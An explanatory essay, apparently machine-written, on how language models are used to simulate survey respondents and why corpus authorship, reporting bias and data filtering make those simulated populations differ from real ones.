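# How Training Text Shapes the People Language Models Simulate, and Why They Differ from Real Populations

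## Asking a language model to answer as someone else

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Since about 2022, researchers have also used them as stand-ins for people. They describe a person to the model, ask it a survey question, and treat the output as the answer that person would have given. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the state of polling describes companies that ask AI what the public thinks instead of surveying people.

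All of this assumes that a model has learned enough from its training text to answer for other people, and to give their answers in the right proportions. How plausible that is depends on where the answers come from.

### Predicting the next word

A language model is a conditional probability distribution, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the term "silicon sample" for a simulated group of respondents, gives an example. After "Can you come", a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one, but after "Can you eat", the order flips. Software picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The pick is partly random, so the same opening can lead to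 many different continuations. A model therefore has probabilities over possible answers to a survey question rather than a single answer.

Those probabilities come from training. Developers gather a very large collection of text, the corpus, and have the model predict it piece by piece. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network so that later predictions improve (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). This first and largest stage is called pretraining, and a model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. The corpus for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Argyle and colleagues used, was more than 45 terabytes. Most of that text carries no label for its author's age, party or income, so the model has only the words to learn from.

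Learning to predict text may teach a language model about kinds of people, because who is writing affects what comes next. A post that opens with a complaint about property taxes continues differently if a retired landlord wrote it than if a city planner did. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and argues that inferring the persona makes the rest of that speaker's text easier to predict. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) claims that to predict such varied text, a model must model the many kinds of speakers who produce it. "Must" is a bit strong, since the idea that pretraining teaches models to simulate the people in the corpus is a hypothesis, though the training objective makes it a natural one.

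### From base model to assistant

A base model only continues text. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing a quiz.

Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into something people can talk to. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), it may include further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning against a second model that has learned which answers people rate highly, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. The resulting model speaks by default as one character, the Assistant. According to the "persona selection model", a theory summarised in *Story Imprinting* (2026), a model learns during pretraining to simulate many humans, fictional characters and other agents, and post-training then selects and refines one of them.

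A researcher can ask a language model for a retired farmer's opinion in two ways. With a base model, the researcher writes the opening of a document that a retired farmer might have written, and the model continues it. With a post-trained model, the researcher instructs the Assistant to play a retired farmer. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to simulate one side of a conversation. The base models received the dialogue so far in its natural format, while the post-trained versions of the same models also received an instruction to continue as the user. Most simulation work uses the second method because chat models are easier to use. Readers of any study in this field should check early on which kind of model it used.

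### One silicon sample, step by step

A persona prompt is a description or instruction that asks a model to answer as a certain person or kind of person. A silicon sample is the set of answers a model gives under many persona prompts, which the researcher treats as a survey sample. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes nearly the simplest version possible. Its publisher, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has a stake in how silicon samples compare with them, but the procedure is ordinary.

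1. **Draw the profiles.** They took the demographic traits and party identity of 1,500 people who had answered a real Verasight survey. Other researchers start from a census. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, sampled 1,000 profiles for each US state from joint figures on age, sex, race and state. "Joint" means that the figures record which traits occur together. Draw each trait separately and the sample may include somebody who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance.
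2. **Write each profile as a persona prompt.** Morris and colleagues listed each person's traits in a paragraph. Argyle and colleagues had used a string of first-person sentences, such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", that ended in an unfinished sentence for the model to complete.
3. **Ask the question.** The Verasight team gave each persona to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to predict how someone like that would respond. There were three questions: whether the person approved of Donald Trump, which party they would back for Congress, and whether they would limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes.
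4. **Collect one answer per profile.** That makes 1,500 answers to each question. A variant, which the same team tried later, asks the model for a probability on every option: this person is 65 percent likely to approve, 30 percent likely to disapprove, 5 percent likely to say they don't know.
5. **Add the answers up**, for the whole sample and for each group within it. If the profiles contain too many graduates or too few young people, the researcher weights them, as a pollster would.
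6. **Compare the totals with what the humans said.**

Every step involves choices that the written-up result can easily hide. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) identifies four: which model to use, which demographic facts to put in the prompt, how to present them, and what temperature or reasoning effort to set. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely token, and reasoning effort controls how much intermediate text it produces before it answers. No combination is standard, so two teams can both report "a silicon sample of American adults" despite using quite different methods.

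Pew Research Center randomly selects addresses from a list of all US home addresses and writes to the people who live there, so nearly every adult has some chance of being selected. Those people then report their own opinions. In a silicon sample, the survey or census supplies a representative mix of profiles, but the model generates every opinion on the new question without sampling anyone's. Adding a thousand profiles only adds a thousand more outputs from the same model.

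Step six is also not always possible. Researchers need human answers to evaluate the method, but customers usually buy simulated answers because no human answers exist.

### What people want simulated respondents for

People who use language models in place of survey respondents mostly want to save money and time. Only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans respond to a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview, according to Morris and colleagues. The Conversation's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* also attributes the interest in simulated respondents to falling response rates and rising costs. Gallup said in 2026 that it had begun researching the technology. Pew has experimented with it but publishes only real people's answers, partly because it believes polls exist to give those people a voice.

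The most ambitious use of simulated respondents is to replace a survey. A more modest use is to pretest a questionnaire, finding confusing items before paying anyone to answer it. Social scientists can also try out an experiment by showing simulated participants each version of a message, then testing the promising hypotheses on human subjects. Argyle and colleagues proposed using the method this way in US political research. AI developers need many conversations to train or test a chatbot, and having a second model play the customer costs less than using real customers.

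Market researchers also ask models to answer as shoppers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) mentions work by the firm PyMC Labs with Colgate-Palmolive, in which models rated concepts for personal-care products. Political campaigns want simulated focus groups. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team wrote guidelines for parties on when simulated focus groups are acceptable. Novelli accepts their use for brainstorming inside the office, but not for deciding whether to enter an alliance with another party or for finding out how voters make sense of politics in the first place.

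Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, describes the general idea as querying a language model wherever a measurement, experiment or forecast would otherwise involve talking to people. Recht reports multiple startups and hundreds of research papers on this approach, and remains confused about why anyone thinks it is a good idea.

### A public, a group, a person

A silicon sample can be accurate in at least three ways, so asking whether it "works" is too vague. It could match the topline, which is the share of the whole population that gives each answer. It could match subgroup estimates, which are those shares within one group, such as Black adults or Republicans. Or it could match individuals, giving for each profile the same answer as the real person the profile is based on.

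Accuracy at one level, such as the whole population, does not guarantee accuracy at the next, such as the groups within it. Suppose a town is half homeowners and half renters, and that 30 percent of owners and 70 percent of renters want more housing built, so overall support is 50 percent. A model that estimates 50 percent support in both groups is off by 20 points on each, but the two errors cancel and its overall figure is exactly right.

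Suppose the model correctly estimates that 70 percent of the renters say yes, but assigns those answers at random. Its answer will match the actual person's 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it answered yes for every renter, it would match 70 percent of the time, but its estimate for the group would be 100 percent, which is 30 points too high. When the profile includes no other information about a person, giving everyone the most likely answer gets the most individuals right but misstates how the group is divided.

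Different uses need accuracy at different levels. An election poll needs an accurate overall result. A party choosing a message for young Hispanic voters needs accurate results for that subgroup, which a correct national figure doesn't provide. Sellers of "digital twins" have to deliver accuracy for individuals, because each twin simulates one real person using that person's earlier answers or records. In the interview with Karpas, Novelli places digital twins at one end of a range and personas simply invented by a chatbot on request at the other. In between are synthetic populations, which are meant to reproduce the distribution of certain qualities but not to represent any particular person. Argyle and colleagues similarly proposed that the right prompt could bring out a group's pattern of answers, and said explicitly that this did not imply simulating a specific individual.

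### Which thirty-year-old man?

The persona prompt "You are a 30-year-old man" doesn't specify the man's country, job or religion, or whether he has children or follows politics. These are latent attributes, meaning traits of the simulated person that the prompt leaves unstated and the model fills in, openly or by implication. The answer to almost any interesting question depends on them. The prompt fits many possible men, some more probable than others, and the model answers as one of them.

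Kang and colleagues point out that running the same short prompt twice can produce two different people, which is easy to mistake for a malfunction. The man described may be a churchgoing father the first time and a childless atheist the second. The model has made no error, because both men fit the description and the researcher has drawn twice from a distribution. To keep the same man in a second conversation, the researcher has to add the new facts about him to the prompt. A long life story narrows the range of possible people much more than a list of demographic labels does, but even that only approximates a single person.

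In real surveys, too, a profile does not fully determine the answers. Suchecki and Florès describe a human respondent as one of many people who could share a profile, each of whom would answer somewhat differently. Evaluations of silicon samples tend to implicitly apply this view to models, treating the model's answer as a random draw from the people who match the persona. If it were one, enough draws would approximate the public.

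The researcher has a target population in mind, the real group whose answers the simulation should reproduce, such as 30-year-old men now living in the United States. The model draws from what may be called a learned population, the mix of speakers, traits and attitudes implied by the probabilities it assigns to text. Unlike a survey sample, this mix was not drawn from a list of real residents. When a prompt gives only a few traits, the learned population determines the simulated man's other traits, and therefore his answers.

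Comparing a model's answers with a good survey can show whether the simulated and real populations differ, at least for one model and one set of questions. The comparison alone cannot show whether the training text caused the difference, because post-training, the wording of the prompt and the software's settings also affect the answers.

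## Why found text gives a model a different population

Even if pretraining worked perfectly, so that a base model's probabilities exactly matched those of its training text, the 30-year-old men the model simulates could still differ from real ones.

### Text as a mixture of speakers

Kang and colleagues treat every piece of text as the work of some speaker in some state. Let u be an utterance, c the context that comes before it, and z everything about the speaker that affects the words, such as beliefs, mood and goals. The probability of an utterance is then an average over possible speakers:

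p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here p(z | c) is how likely each kind of speaker is in that context, and p(u | c, z) is how likely that kind of speaker is to say u. Suppose tenants write 60 percent of the replies in an online thread about rent control and favour it in 90 percent of them, while landlords write the rest and favour it in 20 percent of theirs. The chance that a reply favours rent control is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62 percent. The 60 percent is the tenants' share of the replies, which may be very different from their share of the town's population.

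In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) built a toy encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. Type A believes one set of propositions, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten propositions by one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and had it generate new ones. About 31 percent were consistent with a type A author, 33 percent with type B, and the other 36 percent only with type O. A simple classifier using the network's internal state at the fifth token could identify the author's type in 98 percent of new articles. Setting the starting state to the average for type A articles made the network produce type A propositions 89 percent of the time.

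So the network learned both the types of author and their proportions. If 80 percent of the authors had been type A, about 80 percent of the articles it produced would presumably have been type A, even if type A beliefs were rare among people who wrote nothing.

Real models don't always write as a coherent author would. In a passage Andreas quotes from a GPT-3 family model, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, yet their mother always made it for them in childhood. Andreas therefore claims only that models sometimes infer a partial, approximate picture of whoever produced the text so far. This inference can draw on everything in the prompt, so the condition a simulated subject sees in an experiment can also change who that subject is.

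### What the training objective rewards

Pretraining penalises the model at each token by −log of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average penalty is the cross-entropy. Suppose that after some opening the corpus continues with "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent, and the model gives "yes" a probability of q. Its average penalty is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

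which is smallest at q = 0.7. Kang and colleagues give the general form: minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the corpus distribution to the model's, a measure of mismatch that reaches zero only when the two are identical.

Ideal training with cross-entropy preserves the 30 percent in the example. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 1 would incur an infinite loss the first time a "no" came up. This conflicts with the argument in *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) that simulated groups seem too uniform because cross-entropy rewards the likelier output and so erases differences within a group. If a model loses the 30 percent, the cause is probably imperfect training, the sampling settings or post-training.

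With enough data and training, the model approaches the corpus. Kang and colleagues extend this conclusion from the corpus to people by assuming that "the corpus itself is representative". Better training doesn't make the corpus more representative of the public. Ten times as much text from the same websites would only give a more precise estimate of the same unrepresentative mix of people. Kang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that pretraining corpora are poorly characterised, and they leave open which groups are over- or under-represented.

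The condition is easier to meet for some uses than for others. Kang and colleagues wanted to predict what a person would write next in a conversation, so the right population was people who write in conversations. A pollster's population, however, also includes people who never post anything.

### Weighting people by how much they write

Following the notation of Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, let L be the traits that a persona prompt states. Let w(z) be the average amount of text in the corpus per person of kind z. Then

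p_corpus(z | L) ∝ p_population(z | L) × w(z)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the shares add up to one. If everyone with the same stated traits writes the same amount, w cancels and the corpus is a fair sample of that group. People who write nothing have a weight of zero and vanish from the mix.

In a made-up example, 30 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B hold some strong view, and in both groups, people who hold it write ten times as much as people who don't. If each person without the view writes one unit of text, then for every 100 members of group A, the 30 who hold it write 300 units and the other 70 write 70. People with the view therefore write about 81 percent of group A's text. In group B, they write 100 of every 190 units, or about 53 percent.

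| | Share of people with the strong view | Share of text from people with it |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 81% |
| Group B | 10% | 53% |
| Average of two equal groups | 20% | 67% |

A model that learned these shares would represent a view held by a fifth of the public as one held by two-thirds. It would also widen the gap between the groups from 20 points to about 28. But if 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other held the view, the same weighting would shrink the gap from 20 points to about 10.

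The odds ratio, however, stays the same. The odds of holding the strong view rise from 3:7 to 30:7 in group A and from 1:9 to 10:9 in group B, so group A's odds are still about 3.9 times group B's. A model with this fault could rank the groups correctly, and even get their odds ratio right, but be badly wrong about how many people in either group hold the view. A good correlation between simulated and real answers is therefore weak evidence that the percentages are right.

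### Who writes

A few people write most of what appears online. According to *Census of Twitter users*, about 20 percent of South Korean users produced 92 percent of the tweets. On the South Korean portal Naver News, 75.2 percent of users wrote fewer than ten comments, according to *Network analysis reveals news press landscape and asymmetric user polarization* (2024). This imbalance skews the views found in the text when prolific writers think differently from everyone else, as they did on Naver, where average commenting was highest at the two political extremes.

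*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) has better evidence because it uses nationally representative surveys that include people who never post. The American National Election Studies (ANES) asked respondents how warmly they felt towards each party and how often they posted about politics. On both Facebook and Twitter/X, political posting rose sharply with the gap between a respondent's feelings towards the two parties. w is the same whether strong feelings cause posting or posting causes strong feelings.

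Each group's share of posts can also change quickly. When Törnberg weighted Twitter users by how much they posted, Democrats led by about 45 points in 2020, but by 2024 Republicans had a modest majority, even though the users themselves still leaned slightly Democratic. These figures are rough because Törnberg had to convert answers such as "multiple times per day" into monthly counts, but Twitter text from those two years clearly came from different mixes of people.

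Some people stay quiet because they think others disagree with them. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of twelve political communities on Reddit about topics members considered fit for discussion, and got 439 responses. People who thought their opinion was in the minority stayed silent 72.1 percent of the time, and were half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority. The same opinion can therefore have more weight in one community's text than in another's.

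Figures from Zhao and colleagues also allow a rough guess at a real weight. On the forum r/politics, 74.4 percent of the shared content leaned liberal, while 58.6 percent of active members described themselves as liberal. If members linked only to outlets that shared their politics, liberals would be posting about twice as many links per person as everyone else. People don't link that consistently, so two is a crude estimate, but it is far below the ten in the illustration. With a weight of two, the strong view's share would be 46 percent in group A and 18 percent in group B, or 32 percent overall, which is still 12 points too high.

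### What people bother to write down

In Kang and colleagues' account, z includes passing states as well as lasting traits, so w also varies over one person's life. For example, a passenger might post nothing when a flight lands on time but write three paragraphs when the airline loses a suitcase.

Reporting bias is the difference between how often text mentions something and how often it happens. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats two examples from Gordon and Van Durme's 2013 work: news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common, and web pages may seldom mention that grass is green because everybody knows it. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects this bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the rule that speakers give as much information as the listener needs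 and no more. It found that, in large collections of text, writers mention an object's colour less often when the object has only one typical colour.

Indifference is probably the most underrepresented opinion in found text. People with no view on zoning have little reason to say so unprompted, but survey interviewers often hear "don't know" because they ask. The studies here concern colours and crashes, so extending their findings to opinions is an inference.

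Large models can also learn some things that writers seldom mention. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large ones overcome certain kinds of reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes the improvement as partial. But *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that models that learn from captioned images did poorly at the kinds of reasoning that depend on what captions leave out. Giving the caption writers different instructions restored some of the missing information.

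These findings are compatible if what matters is whether a fact appears anywhere in the training text. Some children's book states that bananas are yellow, and a large enough model can use it. But perhaps no text gives the share of renters in Ohio who don't care about a bill introduced last week.

### Members and outsiders

The weighting formula assumes that text connected with a group comes from its members. But a persona prompt usually contains a label such as "a blind person", and sighted people may have written much of the text containing that label. The mix the model learns for the label then includes anyone who writes about blind people.

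Wang and colleagues tested for this with 3,200 human participants. Some answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then measured whether the answers of four 2023 models, prompted to take on the same identities, were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. On the question of what life is like for someone in the group, applying six measures of similarity to each model gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. When asked about immigration, GPT-4 answering as a person with impaired vision mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

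The effect depended on the task. On questions where identity was relevant but not the subject, such as immigration, the White persona was significantly closer to outsiders in only 15 of 48 comparisons, compared with 32 for the non-binary persona. The effect disappeared on judgments such as whether a message was toxic.

Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the models' answers closer to those of real Black men, though not all the way. The theory would predict this, since authors' names appear beside their own writing more often than group labels do. But all four models had been post-trained, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pretraining text.

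### Why matching the census is not enough

Argyle and colleagues anticipated part of the problem when they proposed silicon samples. Let V be a person's vote and B their background. GPT-3 has learned some joint distribution, which factors as

P(V, B) = P(V | B) × P(B)

Argyle and colleagues pointed out that the model's mix of backgrounds, P(B), comes from internet users and is wrong for most purposes. Profiles from a representative survey correct that mix, and they said this correction is enough as long as the model is right about how people with a given background vote, P(V | B).

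In the illustration above, matching the persona prompts to the census corrects little of the error. Members of group A write more on average than members of group B, so they produce about 66 percent of the text despite being half the population. Across the whole corpus, 71 percent of the text comes from people with the strong view, who make up only 20 percent of the population. If a researcher writes half the persona prompts for group A and half for group B, the imbalance between the groups disappears, but the estimate falls only from 71 percent to 67. Nearly all the error comes from the overrepresentation of people with the strong view within the groups, which the census match doesn't change.

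Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, call the two errors "wrong WHO" and "wrong WHAT", and note that reweighting can fix only the first. Pollsters face a similar problem when people's willingness to answer a survey depends on what their answer would be. In Tigre and Souto's simulations, a standard statistical correction left a bias of less than 0.03 when its assumptions held. When people's chance of responding depended on the outcome the survey was measuring, the bias was about 0.23, and intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time almost never did.

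Demographic matching would be enough if, among people with the same stated traits, how much they wrote was unrelated to their answers. For political questions, matching on age, sex, race and state is unlikely to achieve this. Matching on party and ideology should work better, because they are more closely related to whatever makes people post.

The available results are consistent with this explanation. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports the distance between GPT-4.1-mini's answers to ten ANES questions and human answers, where zero is a perfect match. The distance was 0.090 with a full profile, 0.186 without party and ideology, and 0.265 with no profile. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 study of vote choice by Sen and colleagues in which adding attitudes like party and ideology to the persona had the strongest and most consistent effect on accuracy.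 But party is also the best predictor of how a real person votes, so these gains would appear even if everyone wrote equally often.

Adding more attitudes to the profile eventually makes the simulation pointless. If the prompt states the person's view on the question, the weighting problem disappears, but the researcher already had the answer the simulation was meant to provide.

### Polls are text too

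Besides people's own views, the corpus contains descriptions of populations, such as census tables, sociology textbooks and news stories about polls. A model can learn from these what a population thinks even if most of its members never wrote anything.

The mixture view can partly account for this, because pollsters also write some of the training text. Text that begins "According to a new survey, the share of Americans who" was probably written by someone with representative data, while text that begins "Speaking as a 30-year-old man, I think" was probably written by the kind of person who introduces opinions that way. One model can therefore represent the same public in two different ways, and the prompt affects which one it produces. A post-trained model may also reason from what it has learned about polls before it answers in character, in which case its simulated population is no longer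 just the mix of authors.

Several comparisons suggest that how a model describes a population differs from how it simulates one. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five post-trained models for the opinions of groups such as Democrats and scored the answers by their distance from survey results. GPT-4's average distance was 0.229 when it stated the percentages outright and 0.278 when it produced a run of 30 simulated answers. The probabilities it assigned directly to the answer letters were off by 0.550, worse than the 0.363 from giving every option an equal share. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that most general-purpose models describe a distribution more accurately than they simulate it, though models good at one tend to be good at the other. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), stated percentages and token probabilities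 gave different most likely answers to a large fraction of questions.

Some of this mismatch is unrelated to who wrote the corpus. Meister and colleagues also gave a model the exact bias of a coin in the prompt and asked it to simulate a flip, and its probabilities for heads and tails were still badly off.

Models also reproduce published statistics with limited accuracy. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested models against ten US datasets on subjects such as income, health, drug use and crime. A score of 0 meant a model did no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 meant its answers were statistically indistinguishable from the real figures. On the simpler tasks, the best models averaged 22 when asked about a person ("Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?") and 41 when asked for the probability directly. On harder tasks, giving the national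 average regardless of the person's traits would have scored 46, and no model clearly beat that. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Instruction tuning made little consistent difference to the scores, so post-training is unlikely to be the main reason they were low. The models did best on subjects such as arrests, degrees and occupations, where government websites publish detailed tables. They seem to have learned from published figures, though Plečko and colleagues found no sign that they had memorised the particular questions.

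### What would count for and against the theory

If the theory is right, a model should overstate the views of people who write a lot and understate indifference, and researchers should be able to predict both errors from surveys of who posts. Retraining on a corpus with a different mix of authors should change the simulated public in the same direction, while adding more text of the same kind should not reduce the errors. The errors should already appear in base models, before post-training shifts the simulated public further.

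Simulations should also do better on questions that pollsters ask often. Tigre and Souto cite a 2025 comparison by Morris and colleagues that fits this prediction. The error was at most about 4 points on a frequently polled question, but between 9.8 and 18.2 points on new questions about immigration. This is only one comparison, and the new questions may have been harder for other reasons.

Some findings don't fit well with the theory that a model has simply learned from too many people of one kind, which should make its answers lean the same way on most subjects. *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) reports that the bias varies randomly from one topic to the next, and that the answers on each topic vary too little. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI models with generally liberal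 answers gave conservative ones on religion.

A defender can plausibly reply that w depends on the topic, since devout people write more about religion and gun owners more about guns. But with a separate weight for every topic, the theory could explain any pattern of errors after the fact.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* suggests a more mundane explanation, which is that the order and labels of the options drive models' answers. The 43 models tested on questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey tended to pick whichever option was labelled A. Shuffling the options made the answers close to uniformly random, whatever the model's size or training data. A model that answers at random will most resemble whichever group is most evenly divided, so the resemblance is not evidence of who wrote the corpus. Given the coin result, the problem may be inferring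 opinions from the probabilities of answer letters. If so, a mismatch measured this way is also poor evidence for the theory.

A fair test needs a value for w that doesn't come from the errors w is meant to explain. Researchers can get one by finding out who wrote the training text, or they can run a test without knowing w by changing the text and retraining the model.

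## Audits of training text

Some developers publish the text used to train their models, so researchers can examine it directly. Because nobody can read billions of documents, researchers usually take a sample, sort it with software and have people check a small part of the sorting.

### Left and right in open corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured how much training text is political and which way it leans. They chose three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training corpora don't overlap. They took a random sample of 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of the four pretraining sets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. They also examined two sets used in OLMo 3's post-training.

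Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document left, right or neutral. Their prompt included instructions to look for partisan vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax"), agreement with US party positions, and one-sided coverage. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled it neutral, the final label was the partisan one.

| Text | Used for | Left | Right | Left per right document |
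|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

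Politically engaged documents made up 5.4 percent of the pretraining sets on average and 2.46 percent of the post-training sets. Across all six sets, there were about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio was about two to one in the pretraining sets alone and higher in the post-training sets.

The accuracy of these numbers depends on the classifier. In a test on 2,923 US news articles that people had labelled, it identified 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. Because it missed a larger share of the left-leaning articles, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text may be higher than the table shows.

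The 5.4 percent figure is less reliable. In the same test, the classifier gave a partisan label to 14 percent of the neutral articles. If it did that to web pages in general, false alarms would make up about 13 percent of the sample, more than twice the share it flagged in total. It must therefore make far fewer mistakes on pages such as recipes and product listings than on news, but its error rate on them is unknown. Ceron and colleagues also tested the classifier on documents from Dolma, but only on left- and right-leaning ones, so that test couldn't measure false alarms on neutral documents.

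They also checked the lean by counting documents from 94 known news outlets. In the three corpora that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 percent of the matched documents. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets counted as left-leaning and the count covered only documents that the classifier had already labelled partisan.

The lean also varies widely by issue. In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, while the split on restricting migration was nearly even, with 234 in favour and 280 against. This is the kind of pattern to expect if prolific writers differ from the public more on some topics than on others. The evidence here comes from the text itself rather than from a model's errors.

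### Do models follow their corpora?

To compare text with models, Ceron and colleagues gave each corpus a score on eight policy issues:

(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents supporting a policy and O the number opposing it. RefinedWeb scores 0.59 on environmental protection and −0.09 on restricting migration. For the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one calling for free childcare. Each statement had six wordings and twelve sets of instructions, and the models answered each combination 30 times. That makes 2,160 answers per statement, which they averaged into scores on the same eight issues.

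The average correlation between a model's scores and its corpus's scores was 0.88. The correlation between the OLMo 3 base model and Dolma was 0.92, so the match existed before post-training. Pythia's correlation with the Pile was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

These correlations are high, but each is based on only eight data points. The corpora's scores also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon's answers would probably match OLMo's corpus nearly as well as its own. The result therefore can't show that a model picked up its opinions from the particular text it was trained on. Many people also favour environmental protection, so a model that had learned public opinion correctly might produce a similar pattern.

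*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) addresses that last possibility. It compared models' positions on 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, with both their training corpora and surveys of the public. The models' positions strongly reflected the political leanings of the corpora but did not correlate strongly with surveyed opinion. This is better evidence because it tests the two explanations against each other, but both studies are still correlational, since neither changed the training text and retrained a model.

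### What filters remove

Developers discard much of the raw web before training. If people of kind z wrote an amount of text w(z) and a filter keeps a share r(z) of it, their weight in the corpus becomes w(z) × r(z).

The classic studies examined filters that are now several years old. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell reference text from random web pages, and used its scores to decide which pages to keep. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this classifier in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. For reference text, they used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They then used the classifier to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers, and matched the schools to census figures.

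Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, as was a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. Together, the school and area characteristics explained only 14 percent of the variation in scores between schools.

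Subject matter made a much bigger difference. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. This pronoun effect may matter more for simulating people than the home values do, because people usually give their own opinions in the first person.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studies authors more directly, using the "about" pages where many website owners say who they are. The researchers collected 10.3 million sites with these pages from web snapshots taken between 2020 and 2023, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. About three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among the individuals, the most common occupations were in arts, design, entertainment,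 sports and media.

The GPT-3-style filter kept pages from some occupations far more often than others. When set to keep only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, it kept 38 percent of those by news correspondents, so in terms of r, their weight relative to the average page nearly quadrupled. When set to drop only the lowest-scoring tenth, it dropped 33 percent of those by home inspectors, reducing their relative weight by about a quarter. The milder setting is probably closer to ordinary practice, though developers also combine several filters, and Lucy and colleagues tested each one alone.

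Individuals' pages survived filtering more often than organisations' pages, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations have editors and professional writers. One set of rules removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organisations'. For filters meant to judge quality, a page's topic generally mattered more than its region or whether an individual or an organisation had made it.

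*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested a quality filter that used upvoted web pages as its reference text. The filter removed 45 percent of all sentences but only about 31 percent of those that other tools had classified as harmful, so these sentences made up a larger share of the text after filtering.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to search 12 open corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. They found it in no more than 0.18 percent of the documents in any corpus. They also ran 16 filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream English. But most of the filters gave higher scores to transcripts of ordinary conversation than to song lyrics and tweets. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than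 the filters, because few such transcripts are online.

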